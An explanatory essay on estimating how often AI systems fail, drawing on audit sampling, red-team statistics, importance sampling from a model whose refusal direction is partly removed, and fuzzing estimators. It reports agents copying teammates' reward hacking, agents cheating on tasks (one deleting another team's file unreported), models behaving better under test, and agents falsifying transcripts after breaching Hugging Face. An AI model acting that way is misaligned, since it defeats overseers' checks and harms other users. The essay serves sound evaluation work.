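Hendriks and colleagues were unconvinced by this defence. They were concerned about the chance of approving an account that should fail, and a more precise estimate does not necessarily keep that chance low.

Suppose the tolerable rate in the outage example is 0.239%, or 2,390 failures a month. The chatbot has 2,400, of which 400 come from the outage, so it should not pass. A sample of 2,000 will contain on average 4 ordinary failures and 0.8 from the outage. One failure in the sample gives an upper bound of 2,375 a month, which is below the limit, so testers who project every failure pass the chatbot if they find no more than one. The table uses the Poisson distribution to compare four ways of handling failures from the outage.

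| Rule for failures from the outage | Typical miss | Chance of wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|
| Project them | 1,095 | 4.8% |
| Drop them, counting each once | 1,077 | 9.2% |
| Examine the whole outage if the sample includes one | 1,035 | 5.1% |
| Examine the whole outage in any case | 1,000 | 1.8% |

Dropping the outage failures gives a more precise estimate than projecting them, as expected from the condition above, because a sample contains fewer than one of them on average. But it also nearly doubles the chance of passing a chatbot that should fail. An estimate that is 500 too high adds as much to the mean squared error as one that is 500 too low, and dropping failures reduces this error mainly by lowering the high estimates. An audit wrongly passes a chatbot only when its estimate is too low, and dropping failures makes low estimates more common.

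Examining the outage and adding its 400 failures is much more accurate, even when the testers examine it only because a sampled failure led them to it. Their estimate is still biased, because about 45% of samples contain no failure from the outage, and testers who draw one of these samples never examine the outage and miss its failures. Averaged over all samples, their estimate is about 180 failures too low.

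Testers can remove that bias by checking the month's incident log before they sample and reading every conversation in any outage they find, including outages the sample would have missed. Auditors can follow the same procedure under the PCAOB standard.

The 5.1% figure applies to a single outage with limits set by the server logs. If testers can isolate any number of causes in the same month and set the limits themselves, the situation is closer to the Dutch calculations with many strata, where the chance of wrongful approval rose far above 5%.

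## Why failures found by targeted search do not give a rate

Reading every conversation from an outage is targeted selection, but the chatbot's testers also had a sample from the rest of the month. Many AI tests include only the targeted part. Testers write prompts they expect to cause failures, find that, say, a fifth of them do, and have no sample of anything else.

### The auditing rule

International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), on audit evidence, gives auditors three ways to choose what to test. They can examine everything, draw a sample, or select specific items, such as the largest or most unusual payments. This guidance is in paragraphs A63 to A67 of the Australian version, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2022), but paragraph numbers differ between versions.

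*Audit Sampling* (Ang, 2013), written for accountants in Singapore, restates the rule on specific items with the example of an auditor who tests only the sales above S$10,000. This is not audit sampling, and the results "cannot be projected on the entire population" and provide no audit evidence about the untested sales. Those smaller sales had no chance of selection, and different staff may have handled them under looser controls.

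A targeted search that finds no failures doesn't give a rate either. An auditor who checks only the large sales and finds no errors can't conclude that the small ones are sound.

Auditors often select specific items because it is an efficient way to find errors. All seven firms in the FRC review let their teams test key items and then sample from the rest. But the teams rarely recorded why they had picked an item. When they did, the reason was usually size, such as everything over half of performance materiality (the auditor's working limit for errors), with little or no explanation of why they chose half. Poor records are an even bigger problem in AI testing, because a cut-off in pounds at least defines which items the auditor tested, whereas "500 difficult prompts" doesn't define any set of conversations.

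The rule is too strong if taken literally. If a fifth of the targeted prompts fail, the testers have good reason to worry about similar prompts, but they still don't have a failure rate for other prompts.

### An equation with two unknowns

Suppose that targeted prompts fail 20% of the time. Write w for the share of the chatbot's conversations that resemble those prompts, and x for the failure rate in all its other conversations. The overall failure rate is

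0.2w + (1 − w)x.

The test measured the 0.2 but not w or x, and depending on those two values, the overall rate could be almost anything.

| Share of use like the targeted prompts (w) | Failure rate in other use (x) | Overall rate | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 0.002% | 20 |
| 0.75% | 0 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.15% | about 1,500 |
| 10% | 0 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 30% | about 30% | 299,900 |

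Knowing w, the share of conversations that resemble the testers' prompts, gives a minimum for the overall failure rate but no useful maximum. If the testers search the logs and find that w is 1%, the overall rate could still be anywhere from 0.2%, if no other conversations fail, to 99.2%, if all the others do. The minimum corresponds to 2,000 failures in the month.

That floor also holds only if users' versions of the same requests fail at least as often as the testers' prompts, which failed 20% of the time. Testers may be better than users at provoking a failure. If users' versions fail only 2% of the time, the floor falls to 200.

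The random sample of 2,000 conversations avoids these problems because it measures the overall rate directly, without w or x. It contained three failures, which put the upper bound on that rate at about 0.39%. This bound also limits w. If such prompts fail 20% of the time in real use, they can't make up more than about 1.9% of conversations, because a larger share would by itself push the overall rate above the bound.

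### What a clean search leaves open

Suppose instead that the testers run 500 targeted prompts and none fail. If they drew the prompts at random from some larger set, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in that set is 3.0/500, or 0.6%. They still know nothing about the failure rate on prompts outside the set. If the set makes up 1% of use, the overall rate could be anything from 0 to about 99%.

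*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) distinguishes Q, the distribution of prompts in the test, from P, the distribution that the model receives after release. A test that finds no failures on prompts from Q sets an upper bound on the failure rate under Q, but not under P. The failures might all come from a kind of prompt that makes up almost none of Q and almost all of P. To infer the rate under P from the rate under Q, a tester needs a linking assumption about how the two distributions are related. A developer can check such an assumption against its own production data, as OpenAI has done.

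Kaur also compared test prompts with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The test prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, public sets of 520 and 400 harmful requests. On a measure based on shared words, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A neural network's measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055.

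The benchmarks cover a narrow range of requests, as expected for lists of harmful ones. The comparison shows that benchmark prompts differ from real queries in wording and subject, but it doesn't show how failure rates differ between them. Kaur also says that the real queries represent only ordinary use. Benchmark prompts might closely resemble what attackers type, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

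Testers who find no failures can report how hard they searched instead of a rate. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this for four models. The testers estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get past each model's safeguards, or jailbreak it, and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the tests, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. That figure is useful to anyone worried about attackers with small budgets, and it doesn't depend on w or x.

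### Is a targeted rate at least a ceiling?

The targeted rate is an upper limit on the overall rate only if the model fails no more often in the rest of use than on the targeted prompts. Suppose prompts like the targeted ones make up a share w of use and fail at rate t, while the rest fail at rate x. The overall rate is then tw + (1 − w)x, which is no higher than t only if x is no higher than t. One might expect x to be lower because the testers were looking for failures, but the test did not measure x.

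When a targeted search finds a failure rate of 20%, it is usually safe to assume that the rate in ordinary conversations is no higher, but an upper limit of 200,000 failures per million conversations isn't very useful. A targeted rate of 0.5% would give a much more useful limit, but the assumption is less safe because a low rate may only mean that the testers looked in the wrong place.

Cisco tried two kinds of attack on the same 15 models. Depending on the model, attacks in a single message succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. Spreading the attack over several messages raised the success rate from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, but lowered it for three of Amazon's Nova models. Testers therefore can't assume they have picked the hardest conditions.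 Both rates come from targeted attacks, so comparing them doesn't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

Deployment can also involve conditions that a test lacks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on when AI agents, about 20,000 in total, would cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A tester who ran such agents one at a time would have accurately measured a low rate, but a company that used them in teams could have seen a far higher one. Vaid's rates also come from chosen tasks, so they are no better for predicting what a given company would see.

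The judge can also lower the measured rate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to label cheating in agents' runs. The institute calls the resulting figures lower-bound estimates because the model may have missed some cases.

### One campaign is one trial

In many red-teaming exercises, an expert tries something, sees how the model responds, and adjusts the next attempt. Suppose the expert makes 100 attempts and none succeed. If these were independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 3%. But Kaur argues that the expert has run only one trial, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. If the expert has overlooked a certain kind of attack, the oversight affects all 100 attempts.

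If none of n campaigns succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a whole campaign succeeds is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 95% for one campaign and about 26% for ten. This chance is usually what a developer wants to know about a determined attacker. A campaign counts as a new trial only if it has a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from earlier campaigns. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse such calculations in their own favour by counting attempts, rather than campaigns, as trials.

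The failure rate in a targeted search depends on whether one counts attempts or people. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests by an AI security startup, 4,508 people tried to break 26 models in a public contest in November 2026. They sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts, but 1,179 participants, or 26%, broke a model at least once. Those who succeeded averaged about 133 breaks each, which suggests that many reused attacks that had already worked. Neither percentage measures how often models fail in ordinary conversations, because the participants were trying to make the models fail.

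### Searches that break every model

A high attack success rate may reflect a good attack more than a bad model. To separate the two, Kaur uses a pair of probabilities. One, q₁, is the chance that a search succeeds against a model with an elevated risk. The other, q₀, is the chance that it succeeds against a model with an acceptable risk, which may still fail now and then. If the search fails, the odds that the model is the risky one change by a factor of

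(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If it succeeds, the same reasoning gives a factor of q₁/q₀. The probabilities in this table are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real attacks.

| Success against a risky model (q₁) | Success against an acceptable model (q₀) | Odds of "risky" if the search fails | Odds of "risky" if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | divided by 9 | multiplied by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | divided by 1.5 | multiplied by 1.06 |
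| 90% | 90% | unchanged | unchanged |

All three searches have a 90% attack success rate against a risky model, but only the one in the top row can be used to tell the two kinds of model apart. Five failed searches of the second kind together divide the odds that the model is risky by about 7.6, and a single failed search of the top-row kind lowers those odds even more.

By the same measure, fixed lists of prompts give weak evidence when failures are rare. Suppose a risky model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. A tester would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get as much evidence as one search that finds none gives in the top row. Kaur's argument therefore supports using targeted searches over long lists of prompts, as long as the searches separate acceptable models from risky ones.

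Testers seldom know q₁, the probability that their search finds a failure in a model with the fault, or q₀, the probability that it finds one in an acceptable model. To estimate q₁, they have to run the search on a model known to have the fault. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If the model under test behaves better when it detects a test, a search that finds no failure is also weaker evidence that the model lacks the fault than the formula suggests.

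### What an attack success rate estimates

An attack success rate can still estimate a true probability, but only if the testers define that probability. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the testers have to state which responses count as successes, which distribution of goals the attacks come from, and what conditions apply to the attacker, such as how much access the attacker has to the model.

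The success criteria need to make sense as well as be precise. Testers could define a bad response as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the result would have nothing to do with safety. The judge that marks the responses also only approximates the criteria, often poorly.

Testers must also say how they combine repeated attempts. One model might fail 1% of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, both have an attack success rate of 1%. If testers make 100 attempts per prompt and count a prompt as broken when any attempt succeeds, the first model's rate rises to 63% and the second's stays at 1%. Something similar can happen within a single model. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls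 how random a model's word choices are. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became far more varied.

They were mainly concerned with comparisons between attacks. If a new attack succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%, those figures show that the new one is better only if both are valid estimates of comparable probabilities. They liken comparing mismatched figures to judging a new medical treatment by survival after two years and the old one by survival after three.

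Even when testers draw their prompts at random from a list of harmful requests, the success rate is an estimate for that list, as with any benchmark, and not for a month of conversations. Testers can estimate the rate for the month if they know how likely each conversation was to be included in the test.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Besides running contests, Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its researchers tested 20 models on 25 scenarios, which they keep private so that developers can't train on them. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

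Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

These scores are good evidence of how the models compare on the 25 scenarios, because every model faced the same tasks and the same definition of cheating, the kind of match Chouldechova and colleagues ask for. A gap as wide as 0.8% to 62.8% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, which is just above that interval but also uncertain.

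The scores don't measure how often the agents cheat in real work. A company that gives GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 tasks a month can't conclude from the model's score that it will cheat on 80 of them. The real number could be much lower, because a scenario in a cheating test has to offer some way to cheat and plenty of ordinary tasks don't. It could also be higher if the company's agents work in teams and copy one another, as Vaid's did.

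The average also gives every scenario the same weight. A score of 4% could come from an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. If a company's tasks mostly resemble that one scenario, the second agent could cheat on most of them. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment, so a company could look up the environments closest to its own work, though it would still be assuming that the scenarios resemble its tasks.

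### What a targeted failure does prove

A failure found by targeted search is evidence that the model can behave in this way at all. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model can produce a harmful output under some procedure and that it can't. If the testers' procedure, including its checks, would wrongly report a finding 1% of the time for an incapable model, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable by up to 100. If the behaviour is rare, finding no failure barely changes the odds, however many prompts the testers ran.

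Failures found in a large search need to be reproduced, because the judge's false alarms add up and a tester who reports only the most alarming result may be reporting one of them. Someone should reread the response and run the same prompt again. If the model fails in 20 of 100 runs, the testers have reproduced the behaviour and can estimate a failure rate of 20%, but only for that prompt under those settings.

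If testers find a failure by searching the month's logs, they should add it to the month's known total unless they have already counted it. If they provoked the failure in a laboratory, it doesn't add to that total, because no user had the conversation. A laboratory failure can still be enough to stop a release. For example, if a developer has claimed that a model cannot give instructions for making a nerve agent, one confirmed example disproves the claim, whatever the rate.

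Finding a single failure can even be evidence for a lower failure rate. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, in which a 1% failure rate would produce about five failures on average and a 0.5% rate between two and three. Finding only one failure therefore favours the lower rate, and divides the odds of the higher one by nearly 7. Once reproduced, that failure is still strong evidence that the model can produce the harmful output.

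## When targeted tests can be converted into a rate

The case against projecting targeted finds applies when nobody knows how likely the tester was to choose each item. Testers who know those odds can correct for them, however uneven they are. Auditors already do this when they sample individual units of money. A €10,000 invoice is then a hundred times as likely to be selected as a €100 one, and the projection allows for the difference. ISA 530 requires every item to have a chance of selection, but not an equal chance.

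### Weighting failures by their odds of selection

Suppose the chatbot's developer runs a filter over the month's 1,000,000 conversations, and it flags 10,000 as suspicious. The testers randomly draw 1,000 conversations from the flagged group and 1,000 from the rest.

| Group | Conversations | Chance of selection | Failures in 1,000 | Each counts as | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
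| Flagged | 10,000 | 10% | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | about 0.1% | 1 | 990 | 990 |

The estimate for the month is 500 + 990 = 1,490 failures. If the testers pooled the two samples, they would get a failure rate of 2.55% (51 in 2,000) and project 25,500 failures, about 17 times too many.

Statisticians call this weighted total the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* defines it as the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled items, where yᵢ is the item's value (here 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise) and πᵢ is the probability that the sample includes it. A failed conversation in the flagged group has a 10% chance of selection and counts as 10 when selected, so over many samples it counts as 1 on average, as does a failed conversation in the other group. The method works as long as every conversation has some chance of selection, because no weight can account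 for failures that the testers could never have drawn.

An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise. If the testers had found no unflagged failures, they would have estimated 500, and with three, 3,470. The upper bound for the unflagged group is 4.75 × 990, or about 4,700, so the bound for the month is about 5,200 before allowing for uncertainty in the flagged group. Three failures in a plain random sample of 2,000 gave a bound of only 3,880. The filter made the result less precise because it caught only about a third of the failures, yet half of the conversations the testers read came from the 1% that it flagged.

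| Design, with 1,490 failures in the month | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| Plain random sample of 2,000 | about 860 |
| 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged | about 990 |
| 130 flagged and 1,870 unflagged | about 750 |
| 1,000 of each, with a filter that catches 90% of failures | about 400 |

The one unflagged failure is the testers' only evidence about the failures that the filter misses. They may be tempted to call it an anomaly because, unlike the other 50, it lacks the features that the filter detects. Leaving it out of the projection and counting it once would cut the estimate by two thirds, from 1,490 to 501. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* describes the general problem that the estimate becomes very variable when some items have a tiny chance of selection. Capping the largest weights would reduce this variability but also lower the estimate, which makes a wrongful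 pass more likely.

Online platforms use the same idea to measure how much rule-breaking content people see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which one model gives each item a risk score that affects the item's chance of selection, and a separate language model judges whether the selected items break the rules. Because the risk score affects only selection, a bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every item has some chance of selection. The language model's verdicts can drift when its developer updates it or the content changes, so the platform has to keep checking them against human judgement.

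Targeting can even depend on what the testers find as they work. Ecologists who find a rare species in one plot often search the neighbouring plots too, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that they correct for this with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Suppose the chatbot's testers sample one conversation in 500, and decide beforehand that whenever one fails, they will read all of that customer's other conversations. If a customer has five failed conversations, the testers will find all five if the sample includes any of them, which has a probability of about 1%. Each failure therefore counts as 100, for a total of 500. If the testers had counted each as 500, as in a plain sample, they would have projected 2,500. The correction works because they fixed the rule in advance and can calculate the probability of finding each failure.

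### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Weighting requires a list to draw from, such as the month's logs. A prompt that a red-teamer makes up has no selection probability to divide by. But once the prompt is fixed, testers with access to the model can calculate the probability of any response, because a language model computes a probability for each word it might write next. They can therefore search for bad responses and still know how likely the model is to give each one.

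Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this to estimate how often a model answers a given query harmfully. The obvious way is to ask the same question many times and count. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, though, about 95% of samples of 500 will contain none. Angell and colleagues instead take the responses from a second model that they have made unsafe on purpose, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This is called importance sampling, and the formula is

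estimate = (1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of responses, p(xᵢ) is the probability of response xᵢ under the original model, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the unsafe one. The judge sets h(xᵢ) to 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the original model has a 0.01% chance of giving a harmful answer and the unsafe model has a 20% chance. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the ratio of the original model's probability to the unsafe model's is the same for every harmful answer, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Out of 500 responses from the unsafe model, about 100 will be harmful. If each harmful response is weighted by that ratio, the weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, which is the original model's rate.

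To build the unsafe model, Angell and colleagues compare the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove while the model is running, without retraining it. If they remove too much, the unsafe model's responses differ so much from the original's that the weights vary widely. To bring the responses closer, they can blend the two models' probabilities for each word, or let the unsafe model write the opening and the original model finish. They try various settings on some of the queries, choose the one that should give the steadiest estimates, and use it for all the queries.

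The unsafe model must be able to produce any response that the original could. This requirement, known as the support condition, corresponds to the rule that every conversation must have some chance of selection. Blending formally meets it, because a word then has zero probability only if the original model also gives it zero, but the probability can still be far too small. With an even blend, each word can be as little as half as likely as under the original model, so a 20-word response could be about a million times less likely. If the original model's harmful answers were mostly responses like this, 500 samples would probably contain none of them, and the estimate would be too low without any warning.

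Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five small open models. Its estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 directly sampled responses, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 responses, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. For flattery and made-up facts, each tested on 20 leading questions, it did at least as well as direct sampling at every sample size, with a larger advantage for rarer behaviours.

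However, direct sampling can't check the smallest estimates, such as the published figure of 5 in a trillion for Microsoft's Phi-4. The comparison on harmful requests left out queries for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful response.

The comparison also doesn't test the judge, because the same judge marked both sets of responses. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the original model's harmless responses, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will be estimated at about 11 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might do harm that the judge doesn't recognise.

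The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so an outside tester who can only chat with the model can't use it. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering. They think it would work for longer conversations, but testers would also have to simulate the user's replies.

The biggest limit for an auditor is that each estimate applies to one exact prompt, and even a harmless rewording can change the probability by orders of magnitude. To get a rate for the month, the testers would have to draw prompts at random from the logs, estimate the failure probability for each, and average the results. This works well if most prompts have a small chance of failing. But if 0.15% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, a random sample of 200 prompts has about a 74% chance of missing all the failing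 ones, and importance sampling won't help.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) try to predict the failures that a small set of prompts would miss. For each prompt, they work out the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities is likely to rise as the model receives more prompts. They estimate how fast it will rise using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

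Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They plot each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line through the ten points, and extend it. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest expected p by the same fraction. In this invented example the fraction is two thirds, so the highest expected p rises from 10^−6 to 10^−4, then to about 10^−2.7 and 10^−1.8.

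| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | about 0.2% | extrapolated |
| 100,000 | about 1.7% | extrapolated |

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were much further off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

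To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence for each substance, so they missed other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, they sampled whole responses and looked for a keyword, and the forecasts were still accurate. Angell and colleagues point out that importance sampling could estimate the probability of harmful answers directly, without relying on a fixed sentence.

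The forecasts also depend on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts. That was true in these experiments because the same model wrote both sets. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach when it fails, or users who find new uses for a model. They also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million.

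Angell and colleagues also predict the risk from unseen prompts, but they calculate it directly from the test results instead of extending a line. If F is the share of test prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1% of test prompts exceed it, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. This doesn't assume a shape for the tail, but it can't predict prompts riskier than any in the test set. If no test prompt exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, even for a billion new prompts.

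The predictions matched the results well, but the test was easy. Angell and colleagues took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, put a random 30% of the 7,725 in the test set, and made predictions about the rest. The chance that all 25 versions of a given request fell on the same side is about 1 in 7,500, so almost every request in the rest had already appeared in the test set in different words. The result supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests, but it is little evidence for predictions about new requests.

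### When the search learns as it goes

Both forecasts treat each prompt as an independent draw from a fixed distribution. A red-teamer who learns from each attempt breaks that assumption, and so do most modern fuzzers. A greybox fuzzer saves any input that reaches new code and alters it to make more, whereas a blackbox fuzzer generates inputs the same way regardless of earlier results.

An estimate based on a greybox fuzzer's whole history can be badly out of date. Suppose a bug needs an input that the fuzzer would produce once in a billion tries. After a million tries, the fuzzer produces an input that is one small change away, and the odds improve to one in a thousand. An estimate based on the first million tries would not reflect this change. Böhme had found that this adaptive bias was large early in a run and shrank as discoveries slowed. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded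 in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing greatly understate the remaining risk. If an engineer stops when such an estimate falls below a limit, the fuzzer may need to run for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

They proposed two corrections. The Reset estimator counts only discoveries made since the fuzzer last added to its collection of saved inputs. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate record for each saved input and averages the results, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) later tested both estimators and an improved version of Mean Local on eight programs. They measured the chance that the next input would reach new code, which is an upper limit on the chance that it finds a new bug.

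| Estimator | Average error | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | factor of about 2,600 | too low |
| Mean Local | factor of about 70 | too high |
| Improved Mean Local | factor of about 33 | too high |

The improved version allows for discoveries that come in groups. In one of Lee and Böhme's illustrations, a single run down a rarely used branch of a program raises the number of code elements seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimator divides that number by the 100 runs and gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. The improved version instead counts the runs that contain such elements, which gives 3 in 100. Its estimates for greybox fuzzing are still far too high, partly because saved inputs that the fuzzer hasn't yet tried to alter get a high default value. For a safety decision, an overestimate is still much better than an estimate 2,600 times too low.

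Another approach removes the effect of the fuzzer's adaptation from the data. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues shuffle the inputs within stretches of a run and treat the result as if a blackbox fuzzer had produced it. They then fit a line through the estimates to predict how quickly the fuzzer will reach new code. For four of the five programs tested, the error was at least ten times smaller than with a method that ignores adaptation.

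Researchers don't yet know whether testers can wait for the bias to fade. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to test a proposed rule that estimates become reliable when the number of code elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. They note that the bias might instead level off or even grow again.

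In red teaming, a long run of failed attacks can make the next attempt look safer than it is, because the attacker may be getting closer to success. Even a perfect correction for this would give only the chance that the same search succeeds on its next attempt, not the chance that an ordinary conversation fails.

### What takes the place of random selection

| Method | Assumption | What the result covers |
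|---|---|---|
| Weighting by selection odds | Every item had a known, non-zero chance of selection | The list that the testers drew from |
| Importance sampling | The unsafe model produces the original's kinds of harmful response often enough for them to turn up | One exact prompt |
| Extreme value extrapolation | Future prompts come from the same distribution, and the trend among the worst prompts continues | Future prompts from that source |
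| Correction for adaptive search | The testers can model how the search changes its own odds | Further attempts by the same search |

A developer with several past releases can also fit a line relating their targeted test scores to their failure rates in production. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) did this for comparison with its own method. Using the line to predict the next model's failure rate assumes that the relationship will hold for that model.

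Testers can draw the sample in a way that makes the assumption behind weighting true. They can only partly check the other assumptions, which depend on how the model, its users or the search behave. A developer who already has the month's logs therefore has little reason to estimate the month's failure rate from red-team results. It would do better to use those results to guide the filter, and to keep drawing some of the sample from conversations the filter passes over.

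## Can the cause of an AI failure be shown to be contained?

A developer with a full month's logs can estimate the month's failures without isolating any of them. Isolating a failure is still worth trying because it can replace part of the estimate with a count, as it did for the outage. The testers must first show that the fault did not affect other conversations. ISA 530 contains no procedure for showing this about a language model, but they can break the task into steps.

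### Testing a claim of containment

In the outage example, the steps would be:

1. Reproduce the failure. The testers cut a copy of the chatbot off from the order database and run the failed conversation 100 times. Suppose it fails 60 times.
2. Name the cause, and check it by changing nothing else. The testers reconnect the database and run the same conversation another 100 times. If it never fails, the lost connection almost certainly made the difference.
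3. Define the boundary by something that the logs record for every conversation, here the hour in which the chatbot could not reach the database.
4. Examine all 4,000 conversations inside the boundary.
5. Sample conversations outside it and look for the same failure.

The boundary has to describe the cause of the failures, such as "conversations during the outage." A description of the failures themselves, such as "conversations in which the chatbot denied that an order existed," doesn't work because it fits whatever the testers have already found and would leave out a customer who got an invented delivery date from the same fault.

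Sampling outside the boundary can disprove it but can seldom prove it. A single failure of the same kind while the database was working would show that the testers had the cause wrong, or only part of it. But to show that at most 100 of the other 996,000 conversations had such a failure, the testers would have to read a sample of about 30,000 and find none. It takes less reading to check where the boundary is most likely to be wrong, such as the minutes before and after the outage, or times when the database was slow. A targeted sample like this can't give a rate, but the testers don't need one to disprove the boundary.

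Sometimes nobody can carry out even the first step. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR as saying that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Without the model, neither could rerun the failure. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and it could not rule out more skillful falsification that it had missed. If agents can edit the logs, testers may draw the boundary around the cause in the wrong place.

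### Faults in the software around the model

Faults in the software that delivers a model to its users are the best candidates for containment. Such a fault often begins with a change on a known date and affects particular servers or product versions. Other copies of the same model keep working normally, so testers can compare the affected copies with them.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's responses worse in the late summer of 2025. One of them affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5. After a change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, the share peaked at 16% on August 31.

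These are shares of requests that the bug affected, and not all of those responses were bad. Suppose a judge would have failed one affected response in ten. A random sample of 2,000 requests from mid-August would then have included about 16 affected requests and one or two failures, too few to stand out. A sample of the same size at the peak would have included about 320 affected requests and 32 failures.

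Finding the boundary took more than five weeks.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 5 | The first bug begins |
| Late August | Anthropic starts to investigate, as complaints become more frequent |
| By September 9 | Anthropic names some Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, and some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5 |
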